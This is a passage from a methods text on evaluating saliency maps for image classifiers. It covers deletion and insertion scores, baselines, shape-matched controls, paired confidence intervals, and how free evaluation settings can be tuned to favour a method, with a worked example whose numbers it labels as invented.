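Poolpol and colleagues point out that a test can follow either the predicted class or the true one. The choice matters whenever the classifier is wrong, which happened for 43% of the breast scans in their test set. Their results also show why a test needs a fixed range of removal. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better over the first 30% of the steps, with 0.110 against 0.117. An ablation path leaves no choice of range because its boundary conditions fix it.

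A blurred copy and a uniform grey image make a reasonable pair of baselines, because they are unlikely to mislead in the same way. Before scoring any map, the experimenter should run the classifier on each baseline image on its own and replace the image if one class scores clearly higher than the rest, since Picard and colleagues want the classifier to give all classes almost equal outputs on a baseline. Steps of 5% are small enough for most purposes. The experimenter also has to decide how to treat ties and negative values, and whether to smooth the maps.

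### Controls with the map's own shape

A pixelwise random ranking, which orders individual pixels at random, has an expected contrastive score of exactly 1, so it is a good test of the software. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.211 and an insertion area of 0.605 for a random ranking on 200 test images. These give a contrastive score of 1.394 instead of 1. The paper describes the same blurred baseline for both curves, so the most likely explanation is that the software processed the two curves differently.

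A random ranking is less useful as a model of an uninformative saliency map, because it scatters the removed pixels over the whole image, while many real maps group them into coherent regions. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested the effect of this scattering on the network VGG-16. At first, removing random pixels lowered the class score faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. When they removed random pixels only from within Grad-CAM's top region, for example 9,000 of its top 12,000, the score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random removal. Both the position of the removed pixels and their isolation therefore contributed to the fall.

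This effect of scattering cancels out of a random ranking's expected contrastive score, but other advantages don't. A disc in the centre of every image, which contains no information about the classifier, would probably score above 1 for the same reason that always pointing at the centre does well in the pointing game.

The controls should therefore have the same shape as the map. This conclusion and the following choice of controls are inferences, not an established standard:

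- A shifted copy moves the map by a random distance, and the part that leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. It keeps all the values and nearly all the smoothness of the original, but no longer matches the picture.
- A map from another image comes from the same saliency method, applied to a photograph of a different class. It keeps the method's typical shapes and any tendency to favour the centre.

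A map should score higher than both controls. Shifting a map often moves its high values from the object to the background, so the shifted copy is easy to beat. A map from another image usually has its high values near the centre, so it is harder to beat unless the object is elsewhere. Because both controls keep the outlines of real maps, they can also reveal whether the classifier reacts to the shape of the hole.

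Simpler controls cover only part of this. *AnswerMap* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, compares how often the answer changes after removing the region marked by the map and after removing a random region of the same size. This controls for area but not necessarily for shape or position. Iselborn and colleagues add the output of an edge detector as a control, which can show when a saliency method only traces outlines.

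### Two maps on 200 images

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher claims that map A ranks pixels better than map B. The researcher tests this on 200 photographs, using one classifier, 5% steps, and blurred and grey baselines. The pixelwise random ranking scores close to 1, so the software seems to work. The shifted copies of both maps happen to get the same scores, and the maps from other images score slightly lower, so the table shows only the shifted control.

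| Ranking | Contrastive score, blur | Contrastive score, grey |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Map B | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Shifted control | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Two maps, two shifted copies, two maps from other images and one random ranking make seven rankings. Each ranking needs 40 classifier evaluations per baseline, so the test takes 200 × 7 × 2 × 40 = 112,000 evaluations.

The averages alone don't show how much the result depends on the particular photographs. For each photograph, the researcher subtracts map B's score from map A's and calculates the average difference d and the standard deviation s of the differences. With n photographs, an approximate 95% interval is

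d ± 1.96 · s / √n.

If s is 0.30, the interval extends 1.96 × 0.30 / √200 = 0.042 on either side of the average. If s is 0.45 for the comparisons with the control, the interval extends 0.062 on either side.

| Paired difference | Blur | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Map A minus control | 0.37 (0.31 to 0.43) | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) |
| Map B minus control | 0.30 (0.24 to 0.36) | 0.32 (0.26 to 0.38) |
| Map A minus map B | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) |

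Both maps beat the control, but the check doesn't establish which of them is better. Map A does better with blur and map B with grey, and neither interval includes zero. More photographs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the ranking depends on the baseline. A researcher who had used only blur would have reported that map A was clearly better.

Pairing matters because some photographs allow much higher scores than others, whichever map is used. Suppose each map's scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 across the photographs. If the researcher treated the two sets of scores as independent samples, the interval for blur would run from −0.01 to 0.15 and no longer exclude zero. The separate intervals that Poolpol and colleagues publish for each saliency method don't show how precisely they measured the difference between two methods on the same scans.

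The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent. If several come from the same patient or video, the researcher should average the differences within each patient or video and count patients or videos instead of images. If the differences are strongly skewed, a bootstrap is safer. The researcher draws 200 photographs from the sample with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the average varies.

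Requiring a win with both baselines needs no statistical correction, because a false claim would have to pass two tests. A correction would be necessary if a win with either baseline were enough, or if many maps were compared and whichever pairs differed were reported.

The frames may explain the disagreement. Before scoring, the researcher draws 20 of the photographs at random and decides to view their frames at 25%, 50% and 75% removal, with the class scores beside them and the names of the maps hidden. After scoring, the researcher adds a second group, the ten photographs on which the two baselines disagree most. Suppose many of map A's half-grey frames have "jigsaw puzzle" as their top class, while its blurred frames don't. The grey gaps may be the cause, but it would be unfair to drop the grey baseline and rank map A first, because the researcher has already seen the scores. It is fairer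 to report the observation, choose another baseline and repeat the comparison on new photographs.

### When one map fails

Now suppose map B scores only 1.06 with grey, and everything else stays the same. Its advantage over the shifted control shrinks to 0.02, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.08, so it no longer clearly beats the control. It would still seem to pass if we compared it with 1, the expected score for a random ranking. If its scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval for its mean score runs from 1.02 to 1.10, which is entirely above 1. But that comparison would credit map B with an advantage that a shifted copy of the map also has.

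Map A now leads by 0.07 with blur and by 0.25 with grey, and both intervals exclude zero. The researcher can say that map A ranks the pixels better than map B for this classifier, this kind of photograph and these two baselines. Map B did well with blur but failed with grey, so the researcher can't present its good result as a general one. The failure doesn't prove that map B's ranking is wrong, since the grey frames may be misleading.

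Real maps can fail even the easier control. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the heat maps for DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had a deletion area of 0.544 on 198 images, compared with 0.508 for a random pixel order. The insertion areas were 0.501 for the heat maps and 0.494 for the random order. If both curves used the same replacement, the contrastive scores are 0.957 and 0.986. The heat maps clearly did no better than random, though the gap is too small to show that they did worse. The result may also depend on the training run, because two other runs gave deletion areas of 0.514 and 0.519. For a small vision transformer, an attention-based map had a deletion area of 0.221, far below the random order's 0.480.

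### How free choices can produce a winner

A researcher can also search for settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* to show how easy it is. They considered 18 settings, which combine three step sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blur) and the choice of whether to normalise the saliency values. All these options are common in published work.

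They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the plain gradient, and KernelSHAP, which estimates the contribution of each part of an image by hiding random combinations of parts. On handwritten digits, the plain gradient had the best deletion area when uniform noise replaced the pixels, and LRP had the best when blur did. On 500 small chest X-rays, each of the three methods could come out best, depending on the settings. The table shows the areas with their starting settings and with the settings chosen to favour each method. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

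| Method | Starting settings | To favour LRP | To favour the gradient | To favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Plain gradient | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

In the last two columns, the winner leads the runner-up by only about 2%. Without intervals, those two results look more like ties than wins. A reader who saw only the winner's name wouldn't know how small the lead was, which is one reason to publish paired differences.

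Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for settings that improve the score of a single method, and often cut its area by more than half. Part of that gain is probably an artefact, because the areas seem to be sums over the steps instead of averages, so fewer steps mean a smaller area. A 784-pixel digit takes 28 steps at 28 pixels each but only 14 at 56, which would roughly halve the area for any map. The score of an ablation path is an average, so it avoids this problem.

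On ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient won under the starting settings and under all three manipulated ones, but these four wins out of a possible 18 can give the wrong impression. To counter manipulation, Wickstrøm and colleagues also ranked the methods under every setting and averaged the ranks. On this measure, where lower is better, the gradient came last on ImageNet with 0.41, behind KernelSHAP with 0.33 and LRP with 0.26. It must therefore have done badly under many of the settings whose individual scores they didn't publish.

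Averaging ranks makes it harder to benefit from one lucky setting, but someone still has to decide which settings to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as the extra computation and the ranks' dependence on which other methods are compared. Ranks also leave out the size of the differences, so a lead of 2% counts as much as one of 50%. A practical compromise is to choose two settings for the main claim in advance and publish the results for any others separately.

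### Settings fixed before a held-out test

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, comes close to this. It presents a saliency method for VMamba, a network that processes an image by scanning its parts in several directions. Kakati and Puhan used 1,000 ImageNet photographs for tuning and another 1,000 for the final test. In the main test they replaced removed pixels with the average colour, as they had decided in advance, and in a second test they used blur. They chose all the methods' settings on the smaller of two networks and kept them for the larger one.

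The score here is the contrastive score minus 1, but it is calculated from the network's raw output, so it can exceed 1. In the main test, on the smaller network, MambaLIFT scored 4.16. MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this type of network, scored 3.88, and a random map scored 0.01.

They also fixed what would count as a win:

- Superior: the 95% interval for the paired difference excludes zero, and a separate significance test, corrected for the use of two networks, agrees.
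- Equivalent: the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.
- Non-inferior: the 95% interval lies entirely above −0.10, so the new method is at most slightly worse.

The table gives the 95% intervals for MambaLIFT minus MambaLRP.

| Replacement | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.223 to 0.347, superior | 0.032 to 0.158, superior |
| Blur | 0.003 to 0.118, non-inferior | −0.029 to 0.087, equivalent |

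The result for blur on the smaller network shows why a fixed rule is useful. The interval just excludes zero, so many researchers would have called it a win. Under the rule it counts only as non-inferior, so the second significance test must have failed. Kakati and Puhan therefore conclude that the method's advantage depends on the replacement.

The held-out photographs were important because MambaLIFT had 15 configurations to choose from during tuning and MambaLRP only five, which gave MambaLIFT more chances of a lucky pick. The tuning scores varied a lot. MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP's best configuration only when it used noise images as the reference against which it explains an output, and was behind with an average-coloured or blurred reference. The winning configuration scored 4.10 on the tuning photographs and 4.16 on the new ones, which suggests that its tuning score was not just luck.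 However, both methods had been tuned with average-colour replacement, so blur replacement is the more independent test.

A competing method's settings can matter even more. Kakati and Puhan ran integrated gradients with two references. In the main test on the smaller network, it scored 0.42 with the average colour and 2.54 with noise images. MambaLIFT's lead would have been 3.74 over the first version but was only 1.62 over the second. Kakati and Puhan used the stronger version for their paired comparison, which is the fair choice.

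The study's only uninformative control was a random map. Testing a shifted copy of each saliency map would have shown how much of the saliency maps' large lead over the random map came from the position of the marked pixels and how much came from the shape of the map.

### What each outcome permits

The wording of a claim should follow strictly from the result. In the table, "beats" and "leads" mean that the 95% interval for the paired difference lies above zero. "The controls" are the shifted copy and the map from another image.

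| Outcome | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The average score of the pixelwise random ranking is clearly different from 1 | None, until the experimenter has found the error in the software or the settings |
| The map doesn't beat the controls with either baseline | The test found no evidence that the map's ranking fits the classifier better than a misplaced map |
| The map beats the controls with only one baseline | The ranking does better than a misplaced map with that baseline, which the claim must name |
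| The map beats the controls with both baselines | The ranking reflects what this classifier responds to when these replacements remove pixels from images of this kind |
| Both maps beat the controls, and map A leads with both baselines | Map A ranks the pixels better than map B for this classifier, these images and these baselines |
| Both maps beat the controls, but each leads with a different baseline | Both maps are informative, and their order depends on the replacement |
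| Both maps beat the controls, but at least one interval for their difference includes zero | Both maps are informative, and the test doesn't establish their order |
| Both maps beat the controls, and their difference lies within a margin fixed in advance for both baselines | The two maps rank the pixels about equally well, to within that margin |
| The experimenter changed a setting after seeing the scores | The result is a hypothesis to test on new images |
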